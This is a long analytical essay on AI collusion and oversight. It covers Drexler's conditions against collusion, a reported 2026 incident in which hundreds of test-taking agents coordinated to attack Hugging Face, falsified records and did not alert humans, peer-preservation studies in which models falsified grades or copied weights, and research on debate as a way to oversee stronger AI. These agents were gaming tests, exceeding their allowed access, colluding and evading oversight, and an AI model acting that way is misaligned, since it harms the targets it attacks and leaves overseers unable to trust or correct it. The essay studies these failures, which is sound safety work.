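Drexler wants to limit what the systems are trying to achieve. He recalls a remark by Minsky that even a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could lead an AI to turn everything within reach into chess-playing machinery. That goal sets no limit on time or resources. An AI that had to pick a good move within ten seconds on one computer would gain nothing by seizing more computers. Drexler thinks nearly all practical tasks can have limits of this kind, and that a system working within them has no reason to gather resources or protect itself from shutdown.

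In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler accepts that people may build unified agents, and that a system might behave well in training in order to hide different aims.

### Six conditions that help or hinder collusion

Because some systems might have unwanted goals, Drexler considers what would happen if they tried to work together to deceive people. He lists six pairs of conditions, five from the 2019 version and one, on communication, that he added in 2025.

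| | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| Sensitivity to defectors | The plot works even if some refuse | One defector can ruin it |
| Similarity | The systems share histories and objectives | They have different histories and opposed objectives |
| Communication | Any two can exchange information | Information flows through a few limited channels |
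| Repetition | They deal with one another repeatedly and see what each does | Each decision stands alone and most actions are hidden |
| Shared knowledge | All know these circumstances, and know that the others know | They lack such knowledge |

Collusion is harder to sustain in a larger group because each extra member has to expect a gain and trust all the others. A newcomer can also disrupt an existing understanding. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of France's three mobile phone operators, which avoided selling cheap plans that would have competed with their expensive ones until a fourth operator entered the market in 2012.

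But having many systems gives little protection if a plot needs only a few of them. Hiding a flaw in the flood barrier, by contrast, requires every critic that notices it to keep quiet, so a single honest critic can expose it. The truck maker MAN exposed a European price-fixing cartel on its own and thereby avoided a fine of about 1.2 billion euros.

Similar systems are more likely to have the same goals and make the same choices. Designers can make them less alike by training them differently and giving them opposed jobs, such as having one propose plans and another look for flaws in those plans.

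Colluding systems also have to agree on terms, which is harder if they can exchange only the information their tasks require. This restriction wouldn't rule out collusion, because ordinary messages can carry hidden ones. For example, the European Commission found that container shipping companies were signalling price rises to one another through public announcements, and made them stop publishing their intentions.

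Partners who deal with each other repeatedly can punish one who cheats. In an open auction, cartel members can see when one of them breaks their agreement and can immediately bid against that member. If the bids are sealed, a member can secretly make a better offer and win the contract before the others know. Drexler would get a similar effect by using fixed models that don't remember earlier problems, so that each decision is made independently.

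A system that is willing to collude might still hold back because it doesn't know whether the others are willing. If a critic is willing to ignore a flaw in the barrier but suspects that another critic will report it, the safer choice is to report the flaw first.

A superintelligence might work out a lot about other superintelligences from few clues. Drexler replies that it would then also work out that some of them are unlike it and have the job of exposing deception, and so that colluding is risky. This reply holds only if some of the others would refuse to collude, and designers can't be sure of that just because they gave those systems opposing roles.

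### How much protection twenty systems provide

Suppose a plot succeeds only if all twenty systems join, and each joins with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty join is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. If the twenty are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 95 per cent. The table shows two cases in between.

| Systems | How many the plot needs | Chance of success |
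|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent systems | All 20 | 36% |
| Four independent designs with five copies each | All 20 | 81% |
| Twenty independent systems | Any 18 | 92% |
| Twenty copies that decide alike | All 20 | 95% |

Drexler's conditions depend on one another. Twenty systems provide much less protection against collusion if they are alike or if a plot can succeed without two of them.

Even a 36 per cent chance is far too high for a plot that could kill everyone. Bringing it below 1 per cent would take 90 independent systems, or about 460 if each joined with probability 0.99.

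The calculation also assumes that the plotters get only one attempt. People can step in if a system that refuses also reports the plot, but if it just stays out, the others can try again. With five attempts and independent decisions each time, the chance of at least one success rises from 36 to 89 per cent.

A system's willingness to join in collusion may also depend on what it expects the others to do. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI that cares only about a score that people control. It gets 0.9 for behaving normally, up to 1 for completing its task and 0 if people catch it plotting. Even if a successful plot would bring it a score of 1, plotting is worthwhile only if its chance of being caught is below 10 per cent.

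If such an AI has one possible partner, it has to be at least 90 per cent sure that the partner won't report it. With nineteen independent partners, it has to be more than 99.4 per cent sure of each. Mutual doubt could therefore prevent a plot even if every system would gain from its success. But if they all became confident in one another, joining would be safe, and the probability of 0.95 could rise to nearly 1. So restricting what the systems know about one another may matter more than adding ten more systems.

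### Rules borrowed from human institutions

Human institutions have long experience with collusion, and Idowu and colleagues propose adapting those institutions' rules to AI. Some agencies rotate their inspectors so that they don't become too close to the companies they inspect, and developers could likewise change which AI systems work together and which ones oversee them. Duties should also be separated. The team that trains AI agents to perform well should not decide what counts as evidence of collusion, because it would have a reason to overlook evidence against its own agents.

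Other rules would restrict or exclude systems that collude, but spare the first one to report it. Idowu and colleagues did not test this conceptual proposal as a whole. They cite another group's simulation in which price-setting programs learned to collude, and a penalty for charging more than the market average greatly reduced the collusion. The result is encouraging for simple programs that cannot interfere with the penalty.

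The rules would be harder to apply to AI than to people. A developer could slightly alter a banned system and release it under a new name. Investigators might find that several systems had acted together but be unable to tell which one was responsible, or whether they had colluded or merely learned the same habit from similar data. AI systems might also find new ways to collude faster than regulators could change the rules. The rules can also conflict, since a system with few ways to communicate may be unable to report a plot.

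Rules against human cartels also depend on courts that are stronger than any cartel. MAN's rivals could not take over the European Commission when it fined them, but a superintelligence might be able to take over whoever was meant to punish it.

Officials who receive a report about AI misconduct could be bribed or threatened too. When Clymer and colleagues asked thirty people whether they would report a misbehaving AI that had threatened to make them suffer later, 17 per cent said they would not. The sample is tiny and the question was hypothetical, but the result is a reason to send such reports to several people who don't depend on one another.

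### Sociopaths governed by children

Yudkowsky and Soares reject this whole approach in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They imagine a few children who are supposed to govern a city of sociopaths. At first the sociopaths belong to rival factions, which helps the children stay in charge. The children also use a chest of treasure to reward any sociopath who informs on a plot, but this works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

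The danger of collusion would be greatest if people used misaligned AIs to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to asking a group of sociopaths to complete a ritual that would make children rulers forever. As the ritual nears its end, the sociopaths have a strong reason to unite, because they will never get another chance.

The analogy fits AIs with lasting goals, but it assumes the AIs have such goals. The sociopaths have plans for next year and know that the ritual would ruin them. A system whose only goal is to find faults in the design in front of it loses nothing if people build an aligned superintelligence next year. A closer analogy for Drexler's scheme would be a city where each sociopath sits alone in a room, receives one problem and forgets it afterwards. The children would be much safer there, as long as they kept control of the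 rooms.

Whether training produces systems like this is uncertain. A system given a short task may still have lasting goals, and could do the task well while it waited for an opportunity. A system may also go beyond what its developer meant the task to include. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, were only supposed to be taking a test of hacking skill. Their attack doesn't show that they had lasting goals.

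So the analogy doesn't refute Drexler, but it identifies an assumption he can't yet prove. His six conditions are partly a precaution in case that assumption is wrong. In that case, they would have to work against systems that did resemble the sociopaths, and those systems would have a reason to look for a way around them.

### Whether more systems hide the weak point

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that the complexity of schemes with many AIs mainly makes their weakest point hard to find. They argue that if one AI won't do good work for people, adding more is unlikely to help.

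This is too strong as a general rule, because additional systems can catch honest mistakes. If each of ten critics has an independent 60 per cent chance of noticing a flaw, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 10,000. But the critics provide no protection if they all conceal the flaw, and less than this calculation suggests if they share blind spots.

In the flood barrier example, a weak point could escape notice. The council might have twenty critics from different companies but receive all their reports through one program that summarises them. A plot would then need only the designer and the summariser. The number of systems that could each expose a plot on their own matters more than the total number of systems. People would have to look for weak points like this one every time they changed the arrangement.

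A related objection is that a critic able to recognise a superintelligence's tricks must understand deception very well, which would also help it deceive people. A critic too limited to be dangerous may miss the tricks. Yudkowsky would therefore feel safer, though still not safe, with an AI that thought only about one engineering problem and never about minds, and that had an alarm to warn people if it started thinking about minds.

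Drexler's scheme instead uses systems that understand deception but gives each a limited job, such as listing the faults in one plan. This seems reasonable if the critic has no stake in the outcome, since it would then have no motive to deceive. But nobody can yet inspect a powerful AI and confirm that it has no such stake. Clymer and colleagues propose rewarding AI watchdogs for accurate reports and punishing them for false ones, which works only if people can tell which reports are accurate.

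The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Yudkowsky thinks it is hubris to expect twenty systems far more intelligent than their designer to follow the designer's plan when they could all do better some other way. Drexler quotes Christiano's 2015 view that the argument for collusion rests on many implicit assumptions and that nobody had stated it explicitly enough to assess. Christiano's point is a good reason to study such arrangements further, but it isn't enough for a developer to rely on one, because there might be no second attempt if it failed.

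### Commercial pressure for integrated agents

Even if the scheme worked, companies might prefer something simpler. Customers may want one assistant that remembers their projects, talks freely to other systems and acts without asking.

Drexler replies that large projects already divide their work for good practical reasons. If one opaque system planned a factory, managed its construction and audited the accounts, its owner would have no independent way to find mistakes. He also points out that developers increasingly build products from many components.

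This argument is persuasive about dividing up roles, and it gives companies some reason to pay for independent critics, but it is much less persuasive about memory and communication. Builders work better if they remember past mistakes and can phone the architect, and the same is probably true of AI systems. Idowu and colleagues warn that restricting communication can prevent useful cooperation as well as collusion. It may also be cheaper to run twenty copies of the best model than to maintain twenty different ones. Companies would probably adopt the parts of Drexler's scheme that improve their products and neglect some of the parts that matter most for preventing collusion, unless customers or governments required them.

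### What would survive once the systems can act

Drexler's argument about collusion is mainly about systems that answer questions, and his assumptions fit them best. People can decide what information each system receives, and can compare or discard the answers. Where a simple program can check an answer, as with the security proofs in Drexler's plan for safer software, a false answer would fail the check even if every AI involved had agreed to support it.

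Systems that act in the world are harder to keep apart. An AI that orders steel and writes control software changes things that other systems will later see. A model with no memory could find records of its earlier work, and two systems with no direct connection could learn about each other from what they had built. Partial collusion also becomes more dangerous, because two of the twenty systems might be enough to open the floodgates, even if all twenty had to stay silent to get a bad design approved.

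Acting in small steps would preserve some of the protection. If the council released money and equipment one stage at a time, with different systems checking each stage, a plot would have to get past several sets of checks. This helps only if people can still stop the work and undo a bad step.

Redesign is a greater threat. Drexler thinks AI can improve without any system modifying itself. Some systems could propose a better model, others could test it, and people could decide whether to adopt it, while the models already in use stayed fixed. Redesign would then be one more task within the arrangement. But people would have to understand the changes well enough to notice when one weakened the arrangement, and Christiano expects much of AI development to become extremely hard for humans to follow.

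The arrangement could disappear even if no AI plotted to remove it. Suppose the council asks an AI to make the flood system cheaper, and the AI replaces twenty different critics with twenty copies of the most accurate one. Each critic is now more accurate and the council saves money, but in the earlier example, a plot's chance of success would rise from 36 to 95 per cent. If AI systems also chose their own successors and decided how those successors communicated, humans would no longer control any of the six conditions.

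The arrangement also wouldn't restrain an integrated agent that someone else built. Drexler acknowledges that dangerous agents would remain a threat, and that making their goals impossible to achieve might require a degree of cooperation that people would find hard to reach.

A design for preventing collusion, chosen before the systems were activated, would probably last while people controlled the computers, approved each upgrade and could reverse what the systems did. It might let people use the systems' superhuman abilities to check software or find flaws in plans with much less risk than relying on a single agent. It probably wouldn't last long once the systems ran their own computers and designed their own successors, because they could then remove the conditions that had kept them from colluding.

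## How present AI systems treat one another's misconduct

Drexler's scheme and the hope that rival superintelligences would police one another both depend on AI systems exposing one another's misconduct. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave researchers their first detailed look at what a large group of AI agents does when some of them misbehave. Several smaller experiments tested how models behave when they grade, compete with or monitor other models.

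### The message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a practice program by using one particular flaw and then retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but some found they could leave notes for one another in an internal service they all used to download software.

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. The agents sent one another over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one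 unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the agents were trying to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything, but they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject flags obtained that way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer didn't actually read their records, so they could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

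About 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but few seem to have stayed out on principle. Of the 533 agents that were active while the attack was growing, over 90 per cent joined, and many of those that didn't join probably ran at other times. Agents on the board also worked on other ways to cheat, such as building easier versions of the practice programs or falsifying the records of their own work. Some helped one another look for honest solutions, which the test didn't allow either. The tens of thousands of agents that never used the board may not have known about the attack, so the fact that they didn't join isn't evidence either way.

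### Who objected and who told a person

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines but continued to use stolen credentials.

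In one case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person. The veto worked only because the first agent chose to respect it. On another occasion, an agent announced a risky step, gave the others about forty seconds to object, and went ahead when none of them answered.

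No agent told a person. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six agents that considered alerting humans or reporting the misconduct in some other way. One decided that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others saw no easy way to reach a human and didn't look for one. A few instead raised their concerns on the message board, whose readers included the agents responsible for the misconduct.

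This weakens the case for expecting AI systems to report one another without being asked. But nobody had told the agents to watch for misconduct or given them an obvious way to report it, and they might have behaved differently with both the instruction and the means to report. Even if they had reported it, staff might not have intervened. On 27 June, OpenAI staff traced an alert to agents that were using an improvised message board in an earlier run of the same test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

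The incident shows that hundreds of AI agents that are not superintelligent can organise a large conspiracy within days, without a human plan. It is weaker evidence about how superintelligences with conflicting goals would behave. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, most wanted the same thing, and they had little to lose by sharing information. They also never had to divide anything as valuable as the staple-maker's universe.

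The agents ran into a small version of the trust problem. On 13 July one agent accidentally impersonated another, and agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could confirm who had sent them. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and together they sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A signature proves only who sent a message, and superintelligences that wanted to divide the world would also need to know whether the sender would keep its promise.

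### Grading a model that faces shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that all eight models tested sometimes disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model from shutdown, for example by falsifying its scores or copying its weights to another server.

The scenarios were artificial. In one, a model grades another model's work, and a failing mark will get the other model shut down. The researchers chose work that an honest grader would fail. The grader learns from a company file or a stored memory how well the two have worked together, and a good partner has a trust score of 9.5 out of 10. Few real companies would present a grader with all this at once. The setup resembles the start of a story about whether to betray a friend, and a model trained on many such stories may simply continue this one in the usual way.

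Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, said in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt never mentioned protecting the other model. The grader got its information about the relationship from documents it read during the task, and those documents may still have suggested the behaviour.

Another group repeated the experiments in *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* (2026) on five of the eight models. In most scenarios, they too found that models did more to protect a peer they had worked well with, but they could not confirm the size of the effect. Their results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team's results for Gemini also changed when they ran it again with the same set-up. One reader complained that the findings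 were very hard to interpret without the full transcripts.

Some models, especially two versions of Claude, openly refused the task on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical. Refusals also interfere with human oversight, but people can see them and reassign the task. A false mark is more dangerous because the overseer may believe it.

The experiments show that a model can be biased in judging another even when it has nothing to gain. Developers who use models to grade models could hide whose work it is and what depends on the grade, as universities do. This might work well with present systems, but a superintelligence would probably be much better at guessing what its overseers had hidden.

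### Collusion in a simulated market

Companies in a cartel keep quiet about one another's misconduct because they all profit from it. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models running competing firms would collude, and what would stop them. The study used a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms sold several goods over repeated rounds, and could collude by dividing the goods between them so that each faced little competition.

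An invented example shows why this pays. Suppose two firms can both make two goods at no cost, and the price of each good is 120 minus the number of units on sale. If the firms compete in both goods, each makes 40 units of each good, the price is 40, and each firm earns 3,200. If each firm instead leaves one good to the other, it can make 60 units of its own good, sell them at 60 and earn 3,600. Customers then pay 50 per cent more per unit and get 25 per cent fewer units. A firm could earn an extra 900 in a single round by entering the other's market, but the other could retaliate in the next round.

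The researchers compared three versions of the market, with 90 runs of each. The runs covered six pairings of models. Both firms used the same model in three pairings and different models in the other three. The first version had no rules against collusion, and the second gave the models a written ban. In the third, a public rulebook set out penalties, and an automatic system looked for signs of collusion in the market results and imposed the penalties, without directly changing the firms' decisions.

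| | No rules | Public rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 5.6% |
| Average severity score | 3.1 | 1.8 |

The written ban alone made no reliable difference, which makes sense if the models were pursuing profit. In the invented example, a firm gains 400 a round by dividing the market. If a colluding firm had a 50 per cent chance each round of being caught and fined 1,000, the fines would average 500 a round, and collusion would no longer be worthwhile even for a firm that cared only about profit.

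Written instructions may work better in other settings. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that agents taking ExploitGym were over a hundred times less likely to break into systems outside the task when they had the instructions and software that the company uses in its products. This result is hard to compare with the one on collusion between firms, because OpenAI measured break-ins by agents and changed the software as well as the instructions.

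The market experiment also measured collusion by its results. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that some apparent collusion comes from poor exploration. A firm might specialise in one good because it did well with it early and never seriously tried the other. Still, customers pay the higher price whatever the reason, and the penalties greatly reduced apparent collusion.

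Like the price-setting programs that Idowu and colleagues cite, the firms could not attack the system that fined them. The result therefore supports enforceable penalties only while people control enforcement.

### Models with the job of checking others

Models have done better when assigned to check another model. OpenAI uses a second model to review an agent's riskier actions before they happen, and this reviewer can block them or ask the user. When OpenAI tested the reviewer on records from the Hugging Face incident, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

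These are a company's claims about its own safeguards, made after it knew what to look for. The agents had also put a lot of work into fooling the scorer, but they hadn't been trying to fool this reviewer. Agents that knew about the reviewer might have tried to deceive it too. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 per cent of the agents they studied had falsified parts of their own records, though only in small and obvious tests.

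The investigation was an unplanned test of AI reporting on AI. The records were far too long for people to read, so the investigators asked GPT-5.6 Sol to search them, although copies of Sol had joined the conspiracy and taken part in the attack. Sol found a great deal of misconduct, including by its own copies, and much of what the public knows about the incident comes from this work.

But Sol's accounts were not very reliable. Sol made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, an agent gave malicious code a harmless-looking description, and Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no instance of Sol lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Their finding that agents hardly ever tried to deceive humans therefore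 depends partly on the honesty of a model that was involved.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported another encouraging result, in which AI systems working as researchers mitigated ten alignment failures in other models. This suggests that AI could help correct other AI, which would matter a great deal if people became too slow to do it. But the result is better evidence of ability than of motive, because a model that repairs a fault in another model on request gives up nothing, whereas a superintelligence that exposed a rival might give up a share in a successful plot.

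The models in these more hopeful cases were assigned to check, whereas the agents on the message board kept quiet while doing a different job. A more informative test would give a model some other task, have it come across another model's misconduct, and provide an easy way to tell a person. If the model usually reported the misconduct, even when silence would help with its own task, the fourth premise would look considerably stronger for systems of that kind.

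### Incentives, training, role-play or loyalty

What these results imply for superintelligences depends on why the models behaved as they did.

Task incentives explain much of the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had Sol classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
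| To learn about the scorer or get access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Because another agent assigned the work or they had divided it up | 25 |
| To help other agents or the group | 21 |

Incentives do not fully explain such behaviour, so removing impossible tasks and penalising cheating may not be enough to prevent most of it. Some agents acted against their own incentives by running experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, because the results might help the others. One agent, which still had a very large budget of computing time, hesitated to end its run for the sake of the group. It agreed after other agents urged it to, reasoning that its own chances were probably already close to zero.

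Shared training could explain this willingness to help. OpenAI trains its models to split up work among several agents that exchange information through an official tool. The company believes some models generalised from this and began to cooperate through improvised channels too. In one of the training runs behind the research model, serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply as training went on. The agents on the message board may therefore have treated strangers as teammates. Developers could train against this habit, but if several companies train their models to work in teams, models from different companies might acquire it too.

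Role-play is a more plausible explanation for the shutdown experiments than for the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents were pursuing a practical goal with real tools. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) mentions that models may absorb human ideas about loyalty from their training text, and that safety training against causing harm may extend too far, so that a model treats deleting another model as a harm. None of these explanations makes the behaviour safe. A model playing a loyal friend can still copy the weights if it controls a real server.

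There is little evidence of stable loyalty among AIs. Models that were loyal to other AIs as such should protect them more than they protect people. The replication in *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* tested this on four models by replacing the AI that faced shutdown with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. The models bent the rules about as often for the human as for the AI. The effect of more reasoning also varied by model, with Gemini 3 Flash protecting its peers more often and GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 doing so less often.

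In the Qwen3.5 family of models, larger models generally protected their peers less than smaller ones did. This would be reassuring if the trend continued up to superintelligence, though the larger models may simply have been better at recognising a test.

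## Whether humans could judge between superintelligences that disagree

If one superintelligence exposed another's misconduct, people would still have to decide whether to believe it. Suppose one warns a government that a rival's design for a vaccine factory would secretly let the rival make a biological weapon. The rival replies that its accuser only wants to cripple a competitor. Both understand the factory far better than any official does, so the warning helps only if the officials can work out which system is telling the truth.

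### Checking an answer and finding one

People can often check an answer that they could not have found. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633. But if someone suggests 89 and 97, anyone who can multiply can confirm the answer in a minute. Some numbers hundreds of digits long can't be factored by any publicly known method on today's computers, but a computer can still check proposed factors in an instant by multiplying them. This check works however clever or dishonest the source of the factors is.

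A forecast is much harder to check. Suppose two superintelligences disagree about whether a new constitution would leave a country freer in fifty years. Officials could check the population figures and the arithmetic, but not whether either AI had weighed thousands of influences correctly, and they would have to wait fifty years to see the result. A detailed story might convince them because no single step looks odd, but each added step makes the whole story less likely to be right. If a story has twenty steps, and each has a 50 per cent chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance that all twenty happen is less than one in a million.

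Many questions fall somewhere between these two.

| Question | What a person could check | What the person would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the factors of this number? | Their product | Nothing |
| Does this program leak passwords? | Whether it leaks one when given a particular input | That no other input causes a leak |
| Is this medicine safe? | The results of a trial | That it has no rare or delayed effects |
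| Will this constitution leave people freer in fifty years? | Present-day facts and arithmetic | Nearly everything else |

### Debate between AIs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for people to use one AI to help them check another. Two AIs receive the same question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true, useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

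"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The human judge hears only this line of argument, not everything there is to know about both places. If both AIs argue as well as possible, this is enough to decide between them, because either would have raised any other point that could have won.

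The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues support this claim with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. A judge with little computing power can answer easy questions alone and can check the answers to some harder ones, such as what the factors of a large number are. With a debate, the same judge could settle any question in a much larger class called PSPACE. Roughly, these are the questions a computer with a moderate amount of memory could answer given unlimited time.

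For example, suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are actually 25. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range, and since her figures must add up to 26, at least one of them is false. If she correctly says 15 for the numbers up to 50 and falsely says 11 for the rest, Bob points to the upper half, and Alice has to divide that in two as well. After about seven rounds she is making a false claim about a single number, perhaps that 100 is prime, and the judge can check it. For a billion billion numbers, the debate would need only about sixty rounds.

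The result assumes that neither debater ever misses the best available move. Bob has to know the correct count for every range, which could take an enormous amount of computing. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to achieve all of it. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a version in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computing. But the debaters then have to write out the whole argument in a form that a human could judge, which gives up much of the advantage of a short debate.

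### Flaws that nobody can find

Dividing up an argument exposes a lie only if someone can tell which part is false. Suppose a number hundreds of digits long is the product of two large primes, and Alice falsely claims that it is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob can quickly test whether the number is prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. He therefore knows that Alice is wrong about at least one range, but neither of them can find out which, and she wins if he challenges a range that contains no factor.

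Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, and note that it has also arisen naturally in experiments. It could easily arise with the vaccine factory. The designer might defend the factory with ten thousand claims about pipes, valves and software, and an honest critic might be sure that it could make a weapon but unable to say which claim was false.

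Their solution no longer requires Bob, the estimator, to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still divides her argument into parts. Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true, and Alice must then pick one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low.

In a simplified example, Alice makes ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true, while also saying that they can't all be true. Alice picks a claim and says his estimate is too low. She gains 0.1, the difference between 1 and 0.9, if the claim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she gets 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so a flaw she can't find no longer helps her. If she knew which claims were true, she could always pick one of those and gain 0.1.

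Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice while using roughly as much computing as she does, provided that she divides each claim into only a few parts at a time. Three of the authors found and fixed an error in an earlier version of the main theorem.

Under this method, an honest Alice can count on winning only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn it. If 200 of 300 studies support a drug, the claim that most studies support it would still hold if 40 of them turned out to be wrong. A proof that fails if any one of a thousand steps is wrong is much more fragile, and the judge might reject it even though it is correct.

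Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider rejecting a true but fragile argument the safe way to err. They are right when the factory's designer has to prove that it is safe, since the worst result is that people do without it. But if the accuser has to prove that a factory already under construction is dangerous, this error is not safe, because it would let the work go on.

### How judges have done in experiments

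In early experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked, as a stand-in for greater intelligence. The judge used by Irving and colleagues was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 per cent when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about what a pixel showed.

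By 2024 researchers could run such debates in ordinary language. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and weaker judges did better with debate, especially when the debaters were more persuasive. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AI models as judges. Debate did better than consultancy, in which one AI argues for a randomly chosen answer and the judge asks questions. But when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

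In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on ten little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. One copy defended the true statement and the other the false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

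| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate clearly helped, but about 42 per cent of individual judges still chose the false statement, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Confidence was a useful sign of accuracy, as 75 per cent of the most confident judgements, which made up a little over a quarter of the total, were correct. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy further.

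People might prefer to leave the judging to a weaker AI they trust. Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they tried this. When the AI judges were given no false belief initially, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent. The fall might have been due to chance.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. In its experiments, one model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged the solution. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what it said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise its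 objections instead of checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but it is plausible that people would also benefit more from testing an AI's objection than from weighing how convincing it sounds.

AIs could also learn to exploit a judge's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model trained alone on mathematics problems soon learned to exploit the mistakes of its weaker AI judge. Training it against a critic largely prevented this, but only with limits on the players, because the critic could otherwise learn to fool the judge too.

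The errors of AI judges on a jury are also correlated. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of about 0.7 between the errors of judges using the stronger models it tested, and above 0.94 for a weaker family. Adding more judges would therefore help little, as in the betting market of identical models. Mixing model families did not make the judges' errors independent.

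### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

None of these experiments involved a judge facing a superintelligence. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had AI models of different strengths play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. They measured general ability with Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. A player 400 points behind should win about one game in eleven.

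They then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The table gives the estimated chance that the whole chain succeeds when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer.

| Game | The overseer's task | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
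| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the rest, but a judge choosing sides at random would succeed half the time. Longer chains also create more chances for error.

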